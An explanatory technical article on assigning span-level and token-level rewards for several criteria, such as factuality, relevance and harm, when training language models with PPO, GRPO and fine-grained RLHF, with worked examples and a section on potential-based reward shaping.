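# Span-level and token-level rewards for several alignment criteria within one response

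## Background: how a language model is trained on scores for its responses

Span-level and token-level rewards are scores for parts of a language model's response rather than the whole. Developers use them when they judge responses on several criteria at once, such as factuality, relevance, harm or a format rule. The usual training methods combine those judgements into one number per response and make the entire text more or less likely according to that number. In a multi-task network, the tasks share some layers, but each has its own output layer, which only that task's errors adjust. Those errors also change the shared layers, so they can still affect the other tasks' outputs. A language model, by contrast, has a single output layer for all criteria. Attaching each criterion's score to a span, meaning a run of consecutive tokens such as a phrase or a sentence, is an attempt to recover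 some of that separation within one response. Whether it can work depends on details of how scores change a model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards they earn.

### Generating a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a number (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. A sampler uses these probabilities to draw one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes this process in terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy, which chooses the actions, is the language model,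 seen as a probability distribution over the next token. In this formulation, the complete sequence receives a score only after generation stops at an end-of-sequence token or a length limit.

The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of token probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, use this product, which written out factor by factor is

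$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and, for any position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token, and that sum is what later makes it possible to treat tokens separately.

### Where the score comes from

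Some scores come from a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard training method. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model is trained so that the response they preferred tends to get the higher score. If the two scores are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the model's probability that people prefer the first response is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A difference of 1 means a probability of about 73%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a single score has no meaning by itself. The score also combines whatever criteria the raters used. In Lambert's example, people rating an explanation of opportunity cost must weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness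 together.

Other scores come from a verifier, a program that checks a response against a rule. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 writes out its additions and puts the final answer in a marked box, and the verifier compares the contents of the box with 77. For a programming task, the verifier runs the model's code against unit tests. The score is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. If the verifier checks only the boxed answer, a response with a mistake in its working still scores 1 as long as the box contains 77.

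Both kinds of scorer normally produce a whole-response reward, which is one score for the complete text.

### From a score to a change in the weights

Training aims to raise the expected score, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$, which is the score $R$ of each possible response weighted by its probability. For a given response the score does not depend on the policy's weights, so changing the weights affects $J$ only through the probabilities. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ then turns the gradient into an average over responses that the model itself has sampled, and the logarithm splits into its per-token terms:

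$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

This is the policy gradient. It does not require differentiating the scorer, so the scorer can be a set of unit tests or a neural network.

As an example of one term in the sum, suppose three tokens are possible at some position, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler drew the first. The gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the three logits is +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. Multiplying this gradient by a positive number makes the sampled token more likely and the other two less likely. A negative number does the reverse, and zero has no effect.

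Raw scores are poor multipliers. If all scores happen to be positive, even a bad response gets a push upward, and learning has to rely on good responses getting a bigger one. As *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains, practitioners replace the raw return with an advantage, which cuts the variance of the updates. The advantage $A_t$ is the signed number that measures how much better than expected the outcome was. Subtracting an expectation that does not depend on the sampled token leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities at each position always sum to one and their changes must cancel. The update becomes

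$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Each term is the product of the gradient of a token's log-probability and the advantage $A_t$. The gradient depends on the weights and the text, and is the same whether the response is scored for truth, harm or formatting. Scores affect the update only through $A_t$, so a criterion can affect two tokens of one response differently only if their advantages differ.

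Practical algorithms make other adjustments that vary from token to token, but these don't assess the token against any criterion. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) writes several training methods in a common form, in which each token's log-probability gradient is multiplied by a "gradient coefficient". In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates chosen texts, the coefficient is 1 for every token. In PPO it is the advantage. In GRPO it is the advantage plus a term for how far the token's probability has drifted from that of a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The drift term differs between tokens, but it is calculated only from the two models' probabilities. PPO and GRPO also limit the size of each update by clipping, which sets a token's gradient to zero once its probability has moved past a set margin in the direction of its advantage.

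Setting $A_t$ requires deciding how much of a reward to attribute to each token, a problem called credit assignment. Most methods in later sections start from PPO or GRPO, which assign credit differently.

### PPO: a forecast at every token

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the basis of many early projects in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains a second network alongside the policy, the value function, which estimates the reward still to come at every position. The last token receives the reward model's score for the whole response, and every earlier token receives zero, an arrangement that *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes for a close relative of PPO. Since RLHF implementations rarely discount later rewards, the reward still to come is the same score $R$ from every position. In the simplest version, the advantage is therefore $A_t = R - V_t$, where $V_t$ is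 the value function's estimate just before token $t$.

Lambert illustrates this with a response that ends with a score of 0.73, for which the forecasts climb through 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, the advantages are 0.28, 0.18, 0.11, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. So the tokens do receive different numbers. But the differences come from successive forecasts of one overall score, and the early tokens earn more here only because the forecast was still low when the model produced them. (Implementations usually refine the formula with generalized advantage estimation, which mixes in comparisons between nearby forecasts.)

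In principle, a very good value function could do much of the credit assignment by itself, since its forecast would fall at the point where a response went wrong. Such a function is hard to learn. Shao and colleagues point out that a reward on the last token alone may complicate training a value function that is accurate at each token, and that the extra network is typically about as large as the policy. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) also argues that because the same $R$ enters every advantage, the advantages along a response are strongly correlated and often share a sign, especially when the value function is imperfect. This claim is theoretical, but it follows from $A_t = R - V_t$ whenever the forecasts vary less than the scores do.

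### GRPO: one advantage for the whole response

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without the value function. Shao and colleagues introduced it for mathematical reasoning. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, 64 in their experiments, and the group's average score takes the place of the forecast. Response $i$, with score $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

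and every token of the response gets this same number. The scores may come from a reward model or, as in the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, from a verifier that returns 1 or 0.

For example, a model might generate a group of four responses to the prompt "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?", with a verifier that checks only whether the temperature stated in each response is right.

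| | Response | Factuality score | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. | 1 | +1 |
| B | Water boils at 90 °C at sea level. | 0 | −1 |
| C | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. Everest is the highest mountain. | 1 | +1 |
| D | Water boils at 90 °C at sea level. Everest is the highest mountain. | 0 | −1 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so a correct response is one standard deviation above the mean (+1) and a wrong one is one below (−1). In response B, "Water boils at" gets the same −1 as "90". The method still works because these errors partly cancel across the group. All four responses open with "Water boils at", so those words get +1, −1, +1 and −1, which sum to zero. The values don't cancel at the temperature, where "100" gets +1 twice and "90" gets −1 twice.

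In this group, the remark about Everest gets +1 in response C and −1 in response D, and the two nearly offset each other. That cancellation depends on chance. If D had not been sampled, the irrelevant sentence would have become more probable only because it appeared in the same response as a correct temperature. Larger groups make this less likely but require more sampling. If all the responses in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

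GRPO's objective allows the advantage to vary between tokens in a response. Shao and colleagues also tried a version in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the standardized rewards of all steps that end at or after it. Their step scores still measured a single criterion, the quality of the reasoning.

### Several criteria, one number

With more than one criterion, the common practice is to add the scores before training sees them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe it as the default in recent work: for $n$ criteria, developers compute $r = w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_n r_n$, with weights that express their priorities, and pass $r$ to GRPO as if it were a single score. Adding relevance to the boiling-point example, with equal weights of 1, gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71:

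| | Factuality | Relevance | Sum | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

Response B is false and to the point. Response C is true and wanders off. Both sum to 1, which is also the group's average, so neither contributes anything to the update: no token in B's wrong temperature gets a negative push, and no token in C's right one gets a positive push. The scorers knew exactly what was wrong with each response, and the addition threw that knowledge away. (Standardizing each criterion's scores separately before adding them, which Liu and colleagues propose, rescues other distinctions but leaves this tie in place, since −1 + 1 and +1 − 1 are both zero.)

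Standardizing the total loses further information. Liu and colleagues work through groups of two responses with two pass-or-fail criteria. A group with totals of 0 and 1 receives the same pair of advantages as a group with totals of 0 and 2, about −0.71 and +0.71, although a response that passes both criteria is a better model to follow than one that passes one. (Their figures use the sample standard deviation; the tables above divide by $G$, as Pavlenko and colleagues do, and for a pair that convention would give −1 and +1.)

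Ties of this kind also occur in carefully designed rewards. Pavlenko and colleagues discuss a reward called RLCR, for responses that contain a solution followed by a stated confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a correct solution and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is $c - (q - c)^2$. If the stated confidence is zero, a correct solution scores $1 - 1 = 0$ and a wrong solution scores $0 - 0 = 0$. The two responses get the same score, although only the solution deserves reinforcement in the first and only the confidence report deserves it in the second.

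Unequal weights break some ties between responses and create others. With weights of 0.7 for factuality and 0.3 for relevance, a response that scores 0.7 for factuality and 1 for relevance gets 0.79, and so does one that scores 1 for factuality and 0.3 for relevance. Liu and colleagues found that when one criterion is much easier to satisfy than the others, the model often maximizes the easy one whatever the weights. They also found that it can help to count the easy score only if the hard one has passed a threshold.

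Even when the weights break a tie, every token in a response still gets the same advantage. In the boiling-point group, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give response C an advantage of about +0.53 and response B about −0.53. C's advantage is positive because its temperature is right, but it raises the probability of the whole response, including the sentence about Everest. No choice of weights can prevent this, because the weights are applied to scores that contain no information about which tokens raised or lowered them.

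## What separate task heads keep apart, and the argument that span rewards restore it

The argument for span rewards relies on a comparison with multi-task networks. The strength of that comparison depends on which parts of such a network are actually separate.

### A shared trunk and a head for each task

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) describes the basic design as a single network with one output for each task, all connected to the same hidden layer. One of Caruana's networks received a single line of pixels from a simulated road image. One output predicted the steering direction, and eight others predicted features such as the number of lanes and the position of the road's edges. Later networks usually share many layers, which together are called the trunk. The layers on top of the trunk that belong to one task are that task's head.

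Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, express the design as a composition of two functions. In slightly simplified notation, task $i$'s prediction for an input $x$ is

$$\hat{y}_i = f_i\big(g(x;\, \theta_{sh});\; \theta_i\big),$$

where $g$ is the trunk, with weights $\theta_{sh}$, and $f_i$ is head $i$, with weights $\theta_i$. Each task also has a loss $L_i$, a number that measures the error of its prediction. Training changes the two sets of weights by different rules:

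$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_i} L_i, \qquad \theta_{sh} \leftarrow \theta_{sh} - \eta \sum_j \alpha_j\, \nabla_{\theta_{sh}} L_j.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and the $\alpha_j$ are the task weights. The update rule for the head contains only one task's loss, while the trunk's contains the losses of all the tasks.

Each head produces the output for one task, and that task's loss depends on no other head's output. *Multi-Task Learning with Multi-Task Optimization* (2024) states that task-specific parameters have no influence on other tasks' losses, so each head's weights change only in response to its own task's loss. In symbols, $\nabla_{\theta_i} L_j = 0$ whenever $i \neq j$.

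The trunk has no such protection, as we can see in a network with three weights. The trunk multiplies the input by $s$, and the two heads multiply the result by $a$ and $b$. The input and all three weights start at 1, so both outputs are 1. The target is 2 for the first task and 0 for the second. Each loss is half the squared error, so both losses are 0.5.

One step of size 0.1 on the first task's loss alone raises $a$ and $s$ to 1.1 and leaves $b$ at 1. The first output moves from 1 to 1.21, towards its target. The second output moves from 1 to 1.1, away from its target, although its head has not changed, and its loss rises from 0.5 to 0.605. In *Recon*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) give the general rule that a small step of size $\alpha$ for task 1 changes task 2's loss by about $-\alpha\, g_1 \cdot g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two tasks' gradients on the trunk. In the example,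 $g_1 = -1$ and $g_2 = 1$, so the rule predicts a rise of 0.1, close to the actual 0.105.

The separate heads still let the network meet both targets exactly, with $s = 1$, $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, even though the tasks require conflicting outputs for the same input. A network with a single output could not produce both 2 and 0, and would minimize the summed loss by outputting 1.

### How much tasks interfere through the trunk

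Developers share the trunk because what a network learns for one task can help with another. Caruana's nine-output network had about 16% less steering error than the best network he trained on steering alone. The benefit disappeared on each of his test problems when he shuffled the training signals of the extra tasks, so it came from the information in those signals.

An extra output can also do harm through the hidden layer. In another of Caruana's experiments, a network ranked pneumonia patients by their risk of death. He added an output with a different error measure and ignored it when he used the ranking, so it could affect the ranking only through the hidden layer. The death rate among the tenth of patients ranked safest fell by 10.8%. Among the half ranked safest, it rose by 1.9%, a change small enough that it may be noise.

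Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, as in the three-weight example. They hypothesize that conflict does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. They don't consider conflict harmful by itself, because a small enough step along the average gradient still lowers the total loss. *TRINITY* (2026) found that conflict can also fade during training. In a model for finding highlights in videos, the cosines between the gradients of three task losses were negative early in training and later settled near zero.

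Interference also shrinks when tasks share fewer layers. Shi and colleagues found the shared layers where tasks conflicted most often and gave each task its own copy of them. On images that overlay two objects, with one classification task per object, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 98.1% on one task and from 88.8% to 89.3% on the other, while the model grew by about 1.5%. These gains closed more than half of the gap to two entirely separate networks.

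Ruchte and Grabocka (2021), in *Multi-task problems are not multi-objective*, widened the shared layers instead. On pairs of overlapping digits, this reduced the gap between one shared network and two separate ones from 0.0102 to 0.0013 on a score that combines both tasks' error rates. On another dataset, about half of the gap remained even in the largest network. These are small image classifiers, so the sizes of the effects are weak evidence about language models. But the results show that separate heads leave some interference, and that it can be slight.

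### One response, one output layer

A language model also has a trunk, but normally only one head, so its criteria share both the output layer and the response it produces. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), for instance, the reward function evaluates one completed response on every criterion. In *Meta-Aligner* (2026), a separate reward model for each criterion scores the same response.

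Ruchte and Grabocka distinguish problems in which each loss has its own output from problems in which all the losses apply to the same output. Multi-task learning is the first kind, so developers could train a separate model for each task and lose only efficiency. In training one classifier to be both accurate and fair, by contrast, no weights belong to a single criterion, because both criteria apply to the same predictions. A chatbot's response is like the classifier's predictions, because separate models for factuality, relevance and harm would produce three responses when the user needs one.

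Criteria that share an output can still be compatible. One number cannot match the targets 2 and 0 together, but a text can be true, relevant and polite at once. For such criteria a good response exists, and the difficulty is that the training signal penalizes the wrong tokens. Helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict when a user asks for dangerous instructions, because the words that would make the response helpful are the same ones that a harm criterion penalizes. No division of rewards among tokens can satisfy both criteria in that case.

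Developers can also give a language model a separate output layer, or head, for each criterion. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, with all the heads on one shared trunk. They trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and each pair updated the trunk and the head for its criterion. Each head had its own loss and weights, as in a multi-task network. But only one token can come next when the model generates a response, so developers must either select one head or average the logits of all of them.

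The results suggest that much of the learning happened in the trunk. On competition mathematics, the accuracy head solved 73.5% of the problems and scored 0.867 for engagement, while the engagement head solved 72.7% and scored 0.884. The original model had solved 71.1% and scored only 0.501 for engagement. Most of the gain in engagement therefore appeared in the accuracy head too. (The preferred responses in the accuracy pairs may also have been more engaging, which would have the same effect.)

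Shen and colleagues also tested cases in which helpfulness and honesty favoured different responses. Standard training of a single head on the pooled pairs lowered the honesty score from 0.304 to 0.073, whereas a separate honesty head reached 0.360. Two methods that produce an ordinary single-headed model did nearly as well, reaching 0.339 and 0.350. One weighted the criteria during training, and the other merged the weights of models trained for different criteria. So the drop came mostly from pooling the preferences, and it could be avoided with a single output layer.

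### Four sentences with three faults

Span rewards change where each criterion's score enters the update and leave the output layer as it is. Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises, and the model answers in four sentences of ten tokens each, counting every word and full stop as one token. Scorers for factuality, relevance and harm each find one fault, which scores −1 on that criterion.

| Sentence | Fault | Advantage per token, summed whole-response reward | Advantage per token, strict localization |
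|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast feeds on sugar and gives off carbon dioxide. | none | −3 | 0 |
| Dough rises fastest at a temperature of five degrees. | false | −3 | −1 |
| Paris is the capital and largest city of France. | off topic | −3 | −1 |
| Only a complete idiot would need to ask this. | insulting | −3 | −1 |

The baseline in this example is zero, so the advantage equals the score. The whole-response reward is the sum of the penalties for the three faults, so training makes all forty tokens less likely with a strength of 3, including the ten in the first sentence, which has no fault. In the sentence about temperature, only 1 of the 3 relates to temperature. Each criterion penalizes forty tokens for a fault in ten of them, so 90 of the 120 token penalties fall in sentences that don't have the fault being penalized.

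Under strict localization, each criterion's score applies only to the sentence that caused it. The other 90 penalties disappear. The first sentence gets 0, so training neither penalizes nor rewards it.

A realistic baseline would change the numbers and could make the whole-response version worse. If other responses to the same prompt averaged a total of −4, this one would score 1 above average, and all forty tokens would get +1 before any standardization. Training would then make the insult more likely because the other responses scored even lower on average.

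### The argument in four premises

Research on local rewards contains the main ingredients of an argument for separation. The proposal for fine-grained feedback in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) started from evaluation studies in which categorizing and localizing errors showed which part of a text had which problem. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, object that uniform advantages treat every token as equally responsible for every reward, although a verifier typically evaluates only a small portion of a response. To get from these observations to something like separate heads takes four premises:

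1. Each criterion's verdict depends on identifiable tokens.
2. Different criteria depend on different tokens.
3. Developers can confine a criterion's training signal to its tokens without losing credit due elsewhere.
4. Updates made at different tokens do not disturb one another.

If all four hold, localization gives each criterion something like its own head. The likeness is one of function, since the model gains no new weights:

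| What a task has in a multi-task network | What a criterion would have in one response | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| an output of its own | tokens of its own | 1 and 2 |
| a loss that depends only on that output | an advantage that reaches only those tokens | 3 |
| head weights that no other loss changes | updates that leave other criteria's tokens alone | 4 |

**Identifiable tokens.** A verdict depends only on certain tokens if rewriting all the others would not change it. For some criteria, the relevant part of the response is known in advance. *Zoom-Zero* (2025), a method for answering questions about videos, has the model write its answer and the relevant time interval in explicitly formatted parts, so the developers can tell which tokens each reward applies to.

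Factuality is different because any sentence might be false, so the scorer has to read them all. For factuality, the premise requires the overall score to break down into local verdicts. In the dough example, it does if replacing the sentence about Paris leaves the verdict on "five degrees" unchanged.

A criterion can fail this condition because it applies to the response as a whole. Zhai and colleagues give length as an example of a reward their method cannot localize, and they spread its advantage evenly over all tokens. A criterion can also fail the condition when the error is an omission. In one of their examples, a model gets every argument of a tool call right but leaves out a required tag, so the response fails the format check even though none of the tokens the model wrote is at fault. The condition can therefore hold for one criterion in a training run and fail for another.

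The argument for span rewards assumes that different criteria apply to different tokens. Even if each criterion's tokens can be identified, they may overlap. For example, the model might have put an insult and a factual error in one sentence: "Only an idiot lets dough rise above five degrees." If each span is a sentence, every token in this one gets −2, the sum of the factuality and harm scores, so the reward doesn't separate the two criteria within the sentence. Smaller spans would help here, because the insult is in "idiot" and the error is in "five". They would not help with an accurate step in a set of dangerous instructions, where a helpfulness criterion might give +1 and a harm criterion −1 to the same words. The total is zero, the same kind of tie that summed scores produce for whole responses. The assumption therefore holds only if the overlap is small at the span length developers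 use.

A harmless phrase can make a later fault more likely. If the first sentence about yeast had ended with "as every baker in France knows", the remark about Paris would have been more likely to follow. A whole-response reward gives that phrase a share of the relevance penalty, along with much penalty that the phrase did nothing to cause. Strict localization gives it none. Confining a reward to the span it scores loses nothing only if the choice of earlier tokens does not affect the span's expected score. Excluding later tokens loses nothing, because they cannot change a score that depends only on text the model has already written.

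**Undisturbed updates.** The same weights produce all forty tokens in the example, so training that makes "Paris" less likely after the sentence about temperature also changes weights that determine the probabilities of every token in the sentence about yeast. Two small updates would leave the probabilities of each other's tokens unchanged only if the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities were at right angles. This is the condition $g_1 \cdot g_2 = 0$ from the shared trunk, applied to tokens instead of tasks.

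Taken literally, this premise requires that updates at different tokens not interfere at all. Multi-task networks don't meet that standard, because their tasks interfere through the shared trunk. A fairer requirement is that updates at different tokens interfere no more than tasks with separate heads do. Language models might still not meet it, because their criteria share the output layer as well as the trunk.

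## Fine-grained RLHF: a reward model and a span length for each criterion

Wu, Hu and colleagues introduced fine-grained RLHF, which gives each criterion its own reward model and span length, in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained GPT-2 large to write less toxic text, with toxicity as the only criterion, and T5-large to answer questions, with relevance, factuality and completeness as the criteria. They never trained a model on harm together with factuality and relevance, so their results don't cover a mixture like the one in the dough example. Both models are also very small by current standards, with fewer than a billion weights each.

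### How workers marked the errors

The questions come from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions. Wu and colleagues supplied Wikipedia passages with each question, so a factual error means a statement that the passages contradict or don't support. They trained T5-large to imitate 1,000 human-written answers. This model then answered another 2,853 training questions, plus 500 development questions held out for checks, and crowdworkers marked the errors in its answers.

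Workers chose one of five error types for each span they marked. They could recognize irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent text without consulting the passages. The researchers merged these three types into one criterion, called relevance here, and merged contradicted and unverifiable facts into another, factuality. Missing information has no span to mark, so workers judged it for the whole answer and marked the passage sentences that the answer should have used. They found something missing in 75% of the answers.

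This procedure cannot show whether relevance errors and factual errors fall on different tokens. Workers had to give each span a single error type and ignore factual errors in text that was already irrelevant, so no span could be marked with both. Relevance errors make up 76% of the marked spans and factual errors 24%. The factual share might have been higher if workers had also checked the irrelevant text.

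The rule also covers only the errors that workers marked. During training, the reward models score all of the text, so all three criteria apply to every token. The relevance model scores a span containing the token, the factuality model scores a longer span containing it, and the completeness model scores the whole response.

The researchers chose the span lengths based on where workers agreed. Two workers marked each of 300 answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons) contained a relevance error in 83% of cases, and on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%. They agreed about completeness on 85% of the answers. So the researchers used the sub-sentence as the span for relevance, the sentence for factuality and the whole response for completeness. The percentages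 include agreement by chance, which is high when one verdict is much more common than the other.

For a baseline, the same workers also gave ordinary preferences between pairs of answers, taking every kind of error into account. Marking errors and comparing answers each took them about six minutes per question.

### Three reward models and their accuracy

Each reward model is a Longformer-base, an encoder that reads long texts and outputs scores. The relevance model receives the question and the answer, with a separator before each sub-sentence, and classifies each sub-sentence as having an error or not. The factuality model does the same for full sentences and also receives the passages. Both return +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error". The completeness model returns one score for the whole answer and learns from pairs of answers, like standard reward models.

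| Reward model | What it scores | Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | each sub-sentence | 7,379 with an error, 8,059 without | 69.6% |
| Factuality | each sentence | 1,600 with an error, 3,411 without | 77.8% |
| Completeness | the whole response | 6,821 pairs | 70.9% of pairs |
| Overall preference (baseline) | the whole response | 14,981 pairs | 57.2% of pairs |

The factuality model's lead is smaller than it looks, because a model that always answered "no error" would be right on 68% of the training sentences but only 52% of the training sub-sentences. If the development data have similar proportions, the factuality model beats this baseline by about 10 points and the relevance model by about 17.

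The preference model's accuracy is 57.2%, little better than chance, compared with 70.9% for the completeness model. Wu and colleagues take this gap as support for their view that an overall judgement of a long answer is more ambiguous than a judgement of one kind of error. They may be right, but the two models were trained on different kinds of pairs. The preference pairs record human choices, while the completeness pairs come from an automatic procedure that compared the passage sentences each sampled answer drew on with those behind a worker's corrected answer. The results of that procedure may simply be easier to predict than human choices.

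The relevance model misjudges three sub-sentences in ten, so it often gives a sub-sentence the wrong reward. The researchers examined 20 of its mistakes, and all of them concerned background information, where it is debatable what counts as relevant. The factuality model's mistakes often involved sentences that paraphrased the passages freely. It did better on direct answers to the question. These contained more than 80% of the factual errors that workers had marked, and the model caught more than 80% of those. Higher accuracy might have helped less than expected. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) used the same dataset to train language models with relevance models that ranged from 49% to 69% accuracy, and concluded that more accurate reward models don't always produce better language models.

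### The reward for each token

Wu and colleagues combine the scores in a reward for every token. In slightly simplified notation, the token $y_t$ receives

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\; w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The index $k$ runs over the $K$ criteria, and $j$ runs over the $L_k$ spans into which criterion $k$ divides the response. $R_k(x, y, j)$ is reward model $k$'s score for span $j$, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. $T_j^k$ is the position of the span's last token. $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so the span's whole score is assigned to its last token. The final term penalizes drift from the initial model $\pi_{\text{init}}$ at every token, with strength $\beta$. With one criterion and one span, the formula reduces to the usual whole-response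 reward.

$R_k$ takes the complete response $y$ as input, and an encoder reads in both directions, so the score for an early sentence can depend on later text. Strictly separating the spans would require a scorer whose output for a span doesn't depend on the text after it.

We can apply the formula to the first three sentences of the dough example, using Wu and colleagues' weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. None has a comma, so each is both a sentence and a sub-sentence.

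| Sentence | Relevance | Factuality | Reward on its last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast feeds on sugar and gives off carbon dioxide. | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Dough rises fastest at a temperature of five degrees. | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Paris is the capital and largest city of France. | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The sentence about Paris receives a positive reward because it is true. Training doesn't necessarily make the sentence more likely, since the advantage depends on the value function's estimate, and a sentence that was both true and relevant would have received 0.8. But adding the sentence still gives a higher reward than ending the response before it. The completeness score is given once, at the end of the response.

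The rest of training is ordinary PPO. A single value function predicts the combined future reward, so the rewards for the different criteria are already merged into one number per token when PPO computes the advantages. PPO also passes part of each reward back to tokens before the span, using a rule explained in a later section.

### Detoxification: the same total in different places

The toxicity experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of where rewards are placed. Its prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, 100,000 sentence openings from the web that tend to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2. The scorer is Perspective, a widely used classifier that gives any text a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

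Let $p_0$ be the toxicity score before the response's first sentence and $p_j$ the score after sentence $j$. The whole-response reward for $L$ sentences is $1 - p_L$, and the last token receives it. In the fine-grained version, Wu and colleagues query Perspective after every sentence and give sentence $j$ the reward $p_{j-1} - p_j$, which is the fall in toxicity that it caused. Without discounting, these rewards add up to

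$$(p_0 - p_1) + (p_1 - p_2) + \dots + (p_{L-1} - p_L) = p_0 - p_L = (1 - p_L) - (1 - p_0).$$

Every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. What remains is the whole-response reward minus $1 - p_0$, a number that is the same for all responses to a given prompt. Both versions therefore rank the possible responses in the same order. For example, suppose a response has three sentences and the second is abusive:

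| | Toxicity score so far | Sentence reward | Whole-response reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the response | 0.10 | | |
| After sentence 1 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0 |
| After sentence 2 | 0.70 | −0.55 | 0 |
| After sentence 3 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.40 |
| Total | | −0.50 | 0.40 |

The totals differ by 0.90, which is $1 - p_0$. The sentence rewards put most of the penalty on the abusive sentence. They also give sentence 3 a small bonus, although it does not undo the abuse, because mild text after the abuse lowers the score of the whole text.

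### Reward shaping, and why placement matters at all

Rewards of this kind are an instance of potential-based reward shaping. The method comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who worked out when a developer can add rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, and a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns the extra reward

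$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the number by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is then also optimal without it, and the reverse holds too. If $\gamma = 1$, the potential of the end state has to be zero. Ng and colleagues also showed that other kinds of added reward offer no such guarantee unless one assumes more about the task.

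Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the danger with a cyclist who gets a reward of −1 for every move and 100 for reaching a goal. If each move in the right direction also gets a bonus of 3, riding in circles yields more reward than reaching the goal. This happened in a bicycle simulation by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), whose learner circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres because they had rewarded progress towards the goal without penalizing movement away from it. With a potential-based bonus, riding away subtracts exactly what riding closer added, so a full circle adds no extra reward.

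The toxicity rewards fit the definition exactly if the potential is 1 minus the toxicity score of the sentences completed so far, and zero once the response has ended. For every sentence except the last, the shaping term alone gives a reward of $(1 - p_j) - (1 - p_{j-1}) = p_{j-1} - p_j$. For the last sentence, the reward is the whole-response reward, $1 - p_L$, minus the potential before that sentence, $1 - p_{L-1}$, which is again $p_{L-1} - p_L$.

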